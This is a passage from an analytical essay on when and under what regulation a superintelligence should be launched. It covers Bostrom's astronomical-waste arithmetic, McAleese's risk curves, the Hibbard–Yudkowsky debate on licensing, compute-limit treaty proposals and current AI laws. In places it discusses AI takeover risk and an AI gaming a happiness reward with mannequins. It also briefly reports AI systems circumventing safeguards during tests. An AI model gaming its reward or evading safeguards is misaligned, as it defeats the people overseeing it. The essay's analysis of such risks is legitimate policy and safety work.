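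The inputs are rough. The figure of 10^42, for example, comes from an unpublished manuscript, and the simulated and biological versions of the calculation differ by a factor of a million billion. Bostrom says that all that matters is that the numbers are huge, but their size does not affect the question of timing, because the number of lives cancels out.

### What a percentage point is worth

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should worry far more about the risk that humanity dies out or ruins its prospects before settling space than about the date of settlement. Delaying technology would also lose a great deal, since settling space one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could delay settlement by only years or decades, so never settling space would lose far more.

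He does not spell out the arithmetic, but it is short. Let P be the chance that humanity succeeds, N the number of lives that settled space would support each year, and L the number of years for which it could do so. The expected number of lives is P × N × L. If waiting T years raises the chance of success by Δ, the expected number becomes (P + Δ) × N × (L − T), and waiting pays if

T < L × Δ / (P + Δ)

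N cancels out. If L is one billion years, which is low for a galaxy, raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% is worth a delay of 10 million years. Going from 50% to 51% is worth 20 million, and going from 10% to 11% is worth 91 million. So Bostrom's claim that one percentage point is worth "over 10 million years" is right, and even conservative. Counting lives gives the same result. A billion years would hold 10^45 simulated lives. One percentage point of that is 10^43, and each year of delay loses 10^36, which again gives 10 million years.

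The philosopher Toby Ord later measured the waste instead by how much of the universe moves out of reach as space expands. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) put the loss at about one part in five billion a year, which would make a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk worth a delay of at least 50 million years.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian can replace "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk". He also wrote that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on the date. This is slightly exaggerated, because a year's delay outweighs a gain in that chance of less than about one in a billion, but no team could measure so small a gain. Bostrom used the paper's title, *Astronomical waste*, to mean the value lost through delay. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the phrase notes that writers now mostly use it for the value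 that would be lost through extinction.

### What the ten million years assume

The figure is an exchange rate, and it would be terrible advice. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes from Ord a risk of 1 in 10,000 a century that a natural catastrophe ends humanity's prospects. At that rate, the chance of lasting ten million years is about 1 in 22,000. In practice, the main cost of waiting is the risk of not surviving the wait, as in the break-even rule implicit in Yudkowsky's quarrel with den Otter. This risk shortens the delay that a percentage point can justify:

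| Yearly chance of another catastrophe | Longest delay worth accepting to go from 50% to 51% |
|---|---|
| None | 20 million years |
| 0.0001% (natural catastrophes only) | 20,000 years |
| 0.003% (with nuclear war and climate change) | 660 years |
| 0.1% | 20 years |
| 1% | 2 years |
| 5% | 5 months |

Discounting the future has the same effect as a yearly risk. Someone who values each year 1% less than the one before would accept a delay of two years for the percentage point, not 20 million. Bostrom says, correctly, that the waste would still be huge with some discounting, but the exchange rate between delay and safety is far more sensitive to discounting.

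In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord defends a discount rate of zero for well-being itself. He cites experiments in which people choosing benefits for others hardly cared when the benefits came, and argues that a person's date of birth should not affect how much that person counts. He accounts separately for the probability that humanity will no longer exist. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that anyone who expects a constant yearly chance of extinction should discount the future by that chance. So a low discount rate requires expecting the risk of extinction to be fairly low, as well as treating future people fairly.

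Bostrom's result also requires the impersonal view, which counts people who will exist only if things go well. He noted that someone who counts only people now alive would have to balance safety against speed, a case he returned to in 2026.

The assumption most open to dispute is that delay buys safety. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing all technology usually makes things worse. They let the yearly risk δ depend on the level of technology A. The total risk then depends on how long the world spends at each level:

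cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Getting through a dangerous stage faster lowers the risk of catastrophe only if every technology speeds up together and the danger lasts as long as the stage does. If such a stage carries a 1% risk each year, a world that takes 50 years to get through it has about a 40% chance of catastrophe, while a world that takes 25 years has a 22% chance. The risk from launching a superintelligence, however, comes mostly from a single event, and the paper finds that merely changing the date of such an event can leave the danger as it was. A delay would therefore help only if safety research continued during it.

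Even the small loss that Bostrom attributes to delay depends on what ends humanity. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) distinguishes an end on a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, from an end that progress itself brings about. Bostrom's argument involves the first kind, because stars burn out whether or not anyone has settled around them, so a year's delay loses a year of settled space. If some future invention is bound to destroy humanity, delaying all progress by a year also postpones the destruction by a year, so humanity loses no time.

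### Which technology should come first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had already suggested changing the order in which technologies arrive instead of the speed of all of them, which he called differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a mostly effective ban would be useless against self-replicating nanobots, since a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast each technology arrives, and should slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots should come before many countries or groups can build nanobots.

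Superintelligence is hard to classify under this principle because it is both a danger and a defence. Bostrom counted it among the technologies to promote because he expected it to advance nanotechnology so quickly that less time would pass between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would help with uploading, which matters if uploading is the safer route to superintelligence.

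In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the risk at some point. Like Yudkowsky in *Creating Friendly AI*, which he cites, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology so that it could reduce the later dangers. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk is to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

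Care takes time, so the two halves of this advice conflict, and Bostrom does not say how much speed to give up for more care. The advice is still consistent with *Astronomical Waste*, because in both papers an early launch is right only if it reduces existential risk, and enjoying the benefits sooner counts for almost nothing.

Bostrom's rule of thumb in *Existential Risks*, which he called Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who already knows the probabilities can use it to rank launch dates, but it does not help a team find them out, and Bostrom gave no readiness test. On who should decide, he admitted that how far "we" can control the order in which technologies are developed depends on who "we" are. He wanted countries to cooperate on existential risks but, as a last resort, would have let a powerful nation or a coalition use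 force against a country that insisted on developing nanotechnology without adequate regulation.

### The total-risk curve

In his report, McAleese tries to work out how much speed is worth giving up for caution. He uses a distinction from Bostrom's later work between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war, build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to them. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the creation of a superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the step risk from AI, but state risks build up in the meantime.

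In McAleese's simplest case, the only dangers besides AI are state risks. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by one percentage point. He takes his figures for the state risks from Ord: 1 in 1,000 a century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and less for natural pandemics and other natural disasters. These total about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese concludes that humanity could wait a thousand years without much state risk building up. But on his figures the risk from AI would be gone after fifty years, and waiting the other 950 would add about three percentage points of risk for no benefit.

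Other new technologies make waiting more expensive. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers created by humans, and 1 in 50 for other such dangers, which together make about 8%. McAleese does not calculate a best launch date from these figures, but they are sufficient for a rough one. Spread evenly over the century and added to the state risks, they come to about 0.09% a year. If h is this yearly risk and a(T) is the risk from an AI launched after T years, then

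total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^T × (1 − a(T))

The table below gives two versions. In the first, the risk from AI falls by one percentage point a year, as McAleese assumed. In the second, each year of research removes 2% of the risk that remains, so the risk falls at the same rate at first and then more slowly.

| Years of delay | Other risks so far | AI risk, steady progress | Total | AI risk, slowing progress | Total |
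|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 2.3% | 25% | 26.7% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 21.9% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| 120 | 10.4% | 0% | 10.4% | 4.4% | 14.3% |
| 200 | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 17.4% |

Total risk falls at first, because research removes more danger than waiting adds, and later it rises. The best launch date is 50 years away if research progresses steadily and about 120 years away if progress slows. The lowest total risk is three times as high in the slowing case. Total risk in that case changes little around the best date, so launching 30 years too late adds less than one percentage point, but launching 95 years too early adds more than 17.

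The second version seems more realistic. A reviewer quoted in the comments on the online version of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* doubted that going from 50% to 49% would take as long as going from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that he had expected the number of researchers and the relevance of their work to grow enough to offset diminishing returns. He then added an exponential curve to his graph.

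Both versions rest on guesses. McAleese reached 50% by reasoning that the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had worked on the problem, and that Ord's 10% for this century already assumes a lot of work. Two expert surveys he cites gave 18% and 5% for similar questions. He has no data for the yearly fall of one percentage point. He argues that estimates within a factor of ten are good enough because the risks he compares differ by far more than that. This is true of the state risks, but the best date depends mostly on the other new technologies. If they were ten times as dangerous, the best date in the slowing version would be about 24 years away instead of 120. Both versions would favour launching immediately if the other risks came to 2% a year or more, and Yudkowsky's fear of nanowar implied 4 or 5%.

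McAleese puts that threshold at about 1% because he adds the risks together. But a catastrophe from another cause matters only if the AI would have turned out well, and the chance of that is 50% at the start.

The curve also assumes that a successful launch removes all the other risks. When the reviewer questioned this, McAleese answered that it is nearly true by definition, since an aligned superintelligence would be harmless and powerful enough to deal with the rest. Another commenter pointed out that governments whose interests conflicted with the AI's might go to war against it. If a launch removes only part of the other risks, waiting adds less risk than the table shows. But waiting might also make AI more dangerous. McAleese shares Yudkowsky's worry that cheaper computers would let more teams build a superintelligence. That would raise the AI risk while research was lowering it, and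 could make the best launch date earlier.

### Objections to counting possible people

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) argues that recent defences of longtermism, the view that shaping the far future for the better is extremely important, all rely on the future's astronomical scale, and it includes Bostrom's defence. Some critics reject this appeal to scale because most of the people counted may never exist. *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris* (2024) objects that future people are hypothetical while people alive today are real, and that the future people may never arrive if nobody addresses present suffering. Bostrom could accept the second objection, since it makes relieving suffering a way to reduce existential risk, but the first is a disagreement about who counts morally.

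A defender can reply that people already try to protect hypothetical people, for instance by burying nuclear waste deep enough that it won't harm anyone in the thirtieth century. The critic may answer that somebody will be alive then anyway. But Bostrom points out in a footnote that almost any action with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so who is born. A critic who counts only particular people whom a decision makes better or worse off would therefore have no reason to bury the waste carefully.

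A more moderate critic can care about whoever lives in the thirtieth century without thinking it a loss if nobody lives then. On this view, extinction is bad mainly for the people who die in it. In 2003 Bostrom estimated their loss at about 40 years for each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life, and thought it comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. The position is coherent, and the ten-million-year figure is irrelevant to someone who holds it.

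People who are unsure which view is right can't just average them, because even a one-in-a-million weight on 10^45 lives would overwhelm everything else. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 paper, suggests treating concern for existing people as one caucus in a "moral parliament". Each view would then have influence according to how plausible it is, regardless of how many lives it counts.

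Another objection accepts that possible people count but denies that there will be so many of them. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward* on the Effective Altruism Forum, reducing risk now is worth much less if later centuries remain dangerous. At a 10% risk per century, humanity can expect about a thousand more years, and raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% is worth a delay of only about twenty years. The astronomical figures require a "time of perils" that ends soon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. They reply that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise for a while before falling. Bostrom expected superintelligence to end the perils, so the value of waiting for a safe one depends partly on how much protection it could provide.

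Whether possible people count is also a political question. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers how small a risk of destroying the planet is acceptable. It notes that counting lost generations would make the acceptable risk much smaller, but that counting them is controversial, and it holds that policy should follow the majority's view. One objection is that possible people cannot vote, so a majority of the living might accept a risk that is good only for themselves. But a team that launched, or refused to launch, because of Bostrom's calculation would impose its own answer on the other six billion people.

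## Hibbard's call for public regulation of the launch (2003)

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued on the SL4 mailing list that the decision to launch belonged to the public, acting through elected governments. By his account, most of the list's members wanted no regulation of AI.

Hibbard expected individual researchers to supply the breakthrough ideas, and many of them to want an AI that served everyone. But he thought the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks, and that the owners of the expensive machines would choose the AIs' goals. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to choose differently, by winning regulation and an agency to monitor AI projects and enforce the rules.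 Hibbard therefore worried about AIs that did exactly what their owners wanted, as well as about the builders' mistakes that mainly worried Yudkowsky.

### Why SIAI expected regulation to fail

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Nearly every proposal he had heard assumed that an AI would naturally want to dominate people and that the law should therefore require unbreakable restraints. His own safeguards included letting the AI treat its programmers' statements as fallible evidence, and he expected legislators to see such measures as loopholes to close.

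He also doubted that anyone could check compliance. An inspector can verify that a self-replicating machine encrypts its blueprint, but not that a team of programmers has avoided fooling itself. He compared a Friendly AI law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into cleanly separated parts. Programmers who did not grasp the idea would produce code that only looked modular. He did not believe any law could both be objectively verifiable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. This is a good argument against relying on a checklist, but a law can be useful without providing a guarantee, just as building codes prevent collapses without guaranteeing that a house will stand.

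Yudkowsky relied instead on the brightest researchers, who he expected would lead the field. Hibbard replied that history shows it is dangerous to trust individuals' good intentions. This only partly answered Yudkowsky, who was counting on the researchers' ability. But even able researchers, or the people they work for, can be in a hurry.

Yudkowsky admitted that a review board could help if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he feared the chaos it would cause in all the others. Yet the more teams can launch, the more likely it is that at least one of them is less competent than the board.

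### Three policies and one disagreement about speed

Yudkowsky (2003) answered the critique within a day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, writing that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity. Anyone who wanted an AI to serve profit or conquest, he claimed, would not understand how to make it obey and would destroy the world by accident. He found it hard to believe that a person who had mastered this skill would use it for something "so small and mean". He gave no reason why skill and decency should go together, and Hibbard had already pointed out that wealthy organisations can hire skilled people.

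Yudkowsky conceded that if AIs were not capable of rapid self-improvement, he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics". Hibbard replied on 11 May that government workers already regulate nuclear power, and that Americans had democratically decided to stop building new plants. The example helps both sides, because it shows that officials can oversee a dangerous technology but also that requiring permission can block one for decades. Reactor inspectors also have established physics to work from, which inspectors of a seed AI would not.

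Later that month Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about takeoff speed, since peer review and regulation are relevant mainly to a soft takeoff. Hibbard agreed that timing mattered. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before the Singularity, because machines would need long experience to turn intelligence into good judgement. In a post of 26 May under the same heading, Hibbard (2003) set out three policies:

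- **Prohibit AI**, as Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, had urged in *Wired* in 2000. Hibbard thought it would be politically difficult to decide where to stop a technology that kept creating wealth and relieving people of work. Preventing outlaw AIs would require a worldwide halt to technological progress.
- **Allow AI without regulation**, SIAI's position. He thought this politically impossible, because science fiction had prepared people to be frightened once machines surprised them with their intelligence. They would tolerate unregulated AI no more than unregulated nuclear power. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0".
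- **Allow AI and regulate it**, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives.

Hibbard offered no calculation for his "close to 1.0", and it is as overconfident as Yudkowsky's "completely unworkable". He also thought regulation would do harm if it came before anything approached real intelligence. He wrote that if the takeoff was too fast for the public to react, nobody need worry about regulation, because it would be too late. This concedes too much, because a government can restrict large computers before a takeoff begins.

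Hibbard answered the standard objections to regulation. One was that officials are too stupid to understand AI designs. He replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to convince the inspectors. Another was that rules would slow careful projects while outlaws raced ahead. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, and that a government project could outspend them. The American defence budget alone was then $400 billion. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that the democracies would cooperate and finish first because they were richer.

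### "Name one specific regulation"

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to make a good outcome more likely once officials tried to apply it.

Hibbard answered three days later, admitting that he had no experience of regulation and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. Under his rule, any learning machine that reached a threshold speed would need to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", meaning what its learning rewards. He guessed that the threshold should be about 10^15 mathematical operations a second, low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a human. Harmless programs that needed more power could get exemptions after an inspection. To supply the reward, experts on human behaviour would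 train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

He described two ways to enforce this. The stricter would allow only a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build such machines. The milder would also allow private projects, which the government would license and whose design teams would include its inspectors. To catch cheats, he would start with the chips, because few factories can make them. Every chip faster than N/M operations a second, where M is 1,000 or 10,000, would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one problem and stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. If M is 1,000, a cheat would need a thousand of the fastest unrestricted chips to reach N. Police would also recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

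Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the happiness requirement with drugs, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He argued that the rule would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people. He also wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and he saw the draft as showing how democracy's flaws would be fatal in a Singularity.

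Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

Yudkowsky was right about this. Hibbard cares about his wife, and he learns how she is from her voice. His rule would reward the AI for the signal itself. An AI that could easily tell a person from a mannequin would still have no reason to prefer the person if both produced the same reward. Hibbard later complained that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI unable to make distinctions "trivial to current humans", a remark Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, but an AI can make a distinction without caring about it. Requiring this design by law would also have been worse than one team choosing it, because every legal project would have had to make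 the same mistake. Hibbard himself soon moved beyond hard-wired recognition of emotions.

Officials could enforce the limit on computing power without a theory of friendliness, because inspectors can count chips. In his first reply, Yudkowsky had agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, since they might let people build an AI by brute force without understanding what they were doing. A rule that kept unlicensed learning programs off such computers would delay those people. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could halt the growth of computing power, and in *Creating Friendly AI* he had told anyone who thought it possible to try a worldwide renunciation of nuclear weapons first. But he had asked Hibbard only for a rule that would help if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard gave him one, though in the part of his answer that he treated as mere enforcement. Hibbard therefore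 had the stronger argument about whether a law could do any good, although Yudkowsky had the stronger one about what goals an AI should have.

Hibbard saw ways the limit might fail. His "wild cards" included a project that reached human-level intelligence with 10^11 operations a second, a ten-thousandth of N, and Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStations.

### What an imperfect inspector is worth

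Licensing has to do more than count chips, because somebody must eventually approve a design. Suppose that 30% of finished designs would turn out well, and that an inspector approves 80% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved design is good is

P(good | approved) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

A fallible inspector therefore doubles the odds of a good launch, but takes time to do it. Suppose each inspection takes a year, the yearly risk of another catastrophe is 5%, and a rejected team returns with a new design that is no better on average. The overall chance of a good outcome, V, then satisfies

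V = 0.95 × (0.24 + 0.62 × V)

which gives about 55%, compared with 30% for launching the first design without inspection. An inspector who cannot tell good designs from bad and approves half of each lowers the chance to 27%. The happiness rule might do worse still by favouring bad designs.

So the case for licensing depends on inspectors being able to tell the difference, which Yudkowsky denied with his example of modular code. It also depends on nobody launching without a licence.

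### Politics before the Singularity

By 2005 SIAI had a newer theory, Collective Volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought it improved on the old guidelines but objected that it still "discounts pre-singularity politics". He argued that if politics does not matter, the only way to get a friendly AI is for SIAI to finish first, and he could not imagine it beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense.

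Even if SIAI won, Hibbard expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who faced such a threat in 1977 after he applied for a patent on an encryption device. Hibbard also found a gap in the theory. If the AI failed to work out what humanity wants and decided not to create a superintelligence, others could still create one.

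Hibbard was right about the competition. SIAI never built its seed AI, and large companies now lead the field. He also noted that the government had more or less given up suppressing encryption research, which weakens his prediction of a takeover.

### A prohibition with two conditions

Hibbard had rejected prohibition, but the best-known demand for public control is now for a conditional ban. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the release that day.

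The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Tens of thousands of other people had signed by the end of 2025.

FLI published a poll of Americans at the same time. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who gave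 another answer, even those with no opinion.

Neither condition has a defined measure. Scientific consensus could mean that, say, 90% of qualified researchers surveyed put the chance of losing control of a particular system below 1% after seeing the evidence. The hard part is deciding who is qualified, since the people who know the system best work for the company that wants to launch it. Instead of a survey, an international panel could assess the evidence, as one does for climate science. The United Nations already backs a scientific panel on AI. In September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. By that standard, the condition of scientific consensus is far from met.

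A coalition of unions, churches and advocacy groups repeated the demand in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), but it requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, where the Statement uses "will". A sound theory might be enough to show that somebody can do it, but to agree that it will be done safely, scientists would also have to trust the team, its security and its rivals. The campaign's page *Say No To Reckless AI* goes further than the Statement in another respect. It rules out any AI system designed to improve itself autonomously, which would outlaw a seed AI whatever its intelligence.

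FLI's poll does not measure public buy-in, though buy-in looks easier to measure. Respondents who want development to wait for scientific agreement have not said whether they would approve once scientists agreed. According to a summary of the poll quoted in the forum discussion under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), the 64% want to wait until safety is "proven", a stricter condition than agreement. A proper test would put a specific launch to the public, by referendum or through legislatures. It would also have to include people outside the US, since Americans make up about 4% of the people who would live with the result.

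One objection is that the Statement asks for very little. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that no reasonable version of it would substantially affect AI development for the next few years. He valued the Statement mainly for making it widely known that many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. His forecast already looks doubtful, since Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research.

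The opposite objection is that the proposal asks for too much, because a prohibition that only consensus can lift might last forever. Russell denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description is fair if somebody can say in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise, a minority of scientists could block even a good launch indefinitely, while people kept dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

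### SIAI's successor names a regulation

Yudkowsky's challenge also applies to the Statement, which contains no rule that an inspector could enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the current name of SIAI, which Yudkowsky founded), now proposes enforceable rules for such a prohibition. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. People could go on using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

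To enforce the limits, the coalition would track chips from the factory onwards and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep computing power worth more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, outside a monitored building. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so Hibbard's N now fits on a single chip. Sixteen of them running at half speed would need about four years for a banned run:

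10^24 / (16 × 0.5 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

But they would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks, so the approval rule for medium-sized runs would be much easier to evade than the ban on large ones.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they get more intelligence out of the same number of operations. If their efficiency triples every year, then four years from now a run of 10^24 operations will achieve as much as one of 8 × 10^25 does today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms, though such research is far harder to detect than a building full of chips.

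The scheme closely resembles Hibbard's. Both limit computing power, control chips and use international inspectors, but the new scheme prescribes no goal for the AI, which was the part of Hibbard's proposal that Yudkowsky had refuted. Scher and colleagues admit that their scheme would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian power. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

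They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. In 2001 Yudkowsky objected that the "we" who were supposed to give up a technology did not exist. His successors concede that their agreement still lacks the political will it needs.

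### Permission or disclosure

The laws enacted so far in Europe, California and New York mostly require disclosure. None of them requires a developer to get official permission before starting a self-improving AI.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not need approval before release. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is useful against an ordinary product, but a recall would come too late after the launch of a self-improving AI. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and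 a takeoff might happen in the laboratory.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to regulating what happens inside the laboratory. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules, but a company that discloses a danger can still go ahead. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's 2025 version would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments brought the law close to California's.

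| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Can officials stop a launch beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's licensing draft | A learning machine with 10^15 operations a second | Convince inspectors that the design complies | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Training above 10^22 operations | Obtain approval; stay below 10^24 | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 operations | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | No, but they can order a recall |
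| California's act | Training above 10^26 operations | Publish a framework, report incidents and risks | No |
| New York's act, from 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | No |

China is stricter about products, requiring companies to get regulators' clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. But that rule does not cover an AI that a company does not release.

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of more than twenty countries went further when they issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing AI systems that had circumvented safeguards during tests. They want mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Aguirre, who heads FLI, wants every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, and to halt recursive self-improvement.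 His colleague Brakel, in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), wants limits on self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. Of these measures, only licensing before development would reliably come before a launch.

By contrast, Trump told the United Nations that week that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Soon afterwards he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were trying to set their own safety rules in an unregulated market.

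Hibbard predicted that once machines surprised people with their intelligence, politicians would have to choose between regulating AI and banning it. The public's responses in FLI's poll are much as he expected, but Washington has taken a third option, relying on promises that courts cannot enforce.

### What the United States and China settled

Any rule that covers every serious project needs both the United States and China. In September 2026 their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account the two countries would keep AI "always under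 human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

None of these commitments limits training runs, chips or self-improvement, and neither government has to ask the other before a launch. The incident channel could still prevent a war if one side mistook the other's accident for an attack. But a government can use it only to report an incident that has already happened, and in a hard takeoff that would be too late.

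## Yudkowsky's later rule of launching only when the outcome is known (2004–2008)

Hibbard wanted officials who could stop a dangerous launch, but by the time he published his critique in 2003, Yudkowsky had already decided to stop himself from attempting one. In late 2002, Yudkowsky reviewed the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, worked out what they would have done, and concluded that they would have been fatal. He had no code to run, but he did not think that excused him. He compared himself to a man who had fully intended to build a gun, load it and put it to his own head.

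In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) concluded from this that a builder who does not yet know how to make an AI safe must say "I'm not ready" and go and find out. He had once argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, and had claimed that his arguments allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk, and neither do good intentions or proper scientific method. Even the best available project can kill everyone, because being better than the others does not make it safe. He thought "I'm not ready" was very hard to say in a field that gave people credit for writing code, or at least for asking for money to write it.

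This reverses the advice he had given den Otter in 2000, when he wanted to launch any finished Sysop at once, but the arithmetic behind that advice still holds. His estimate of the odds had changed. He no longer treated a superintelligence's goals as a coin flip and now thought that safe designs were a tiny fraction of all possible ones. He wrote that when he explained this to other builders, they asked how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery. Suppose a team has a 0.1% chance of success today, and each year there is a 5% chance that some other catastrophe strikes first. Waiting ten years is then worthwhile even if it raises the team's chance to only 0.17%.

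### What the AI would be asked to carry out

A builder who waits until the outcome is known has to say which outcome would be good. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced his answer, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful person who knew this would not simply hand over box A. Yudkowsky called the request Fred's decision, and used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

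The AI would extrapolate the volition of the whole human species. It would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that should make it cautious:

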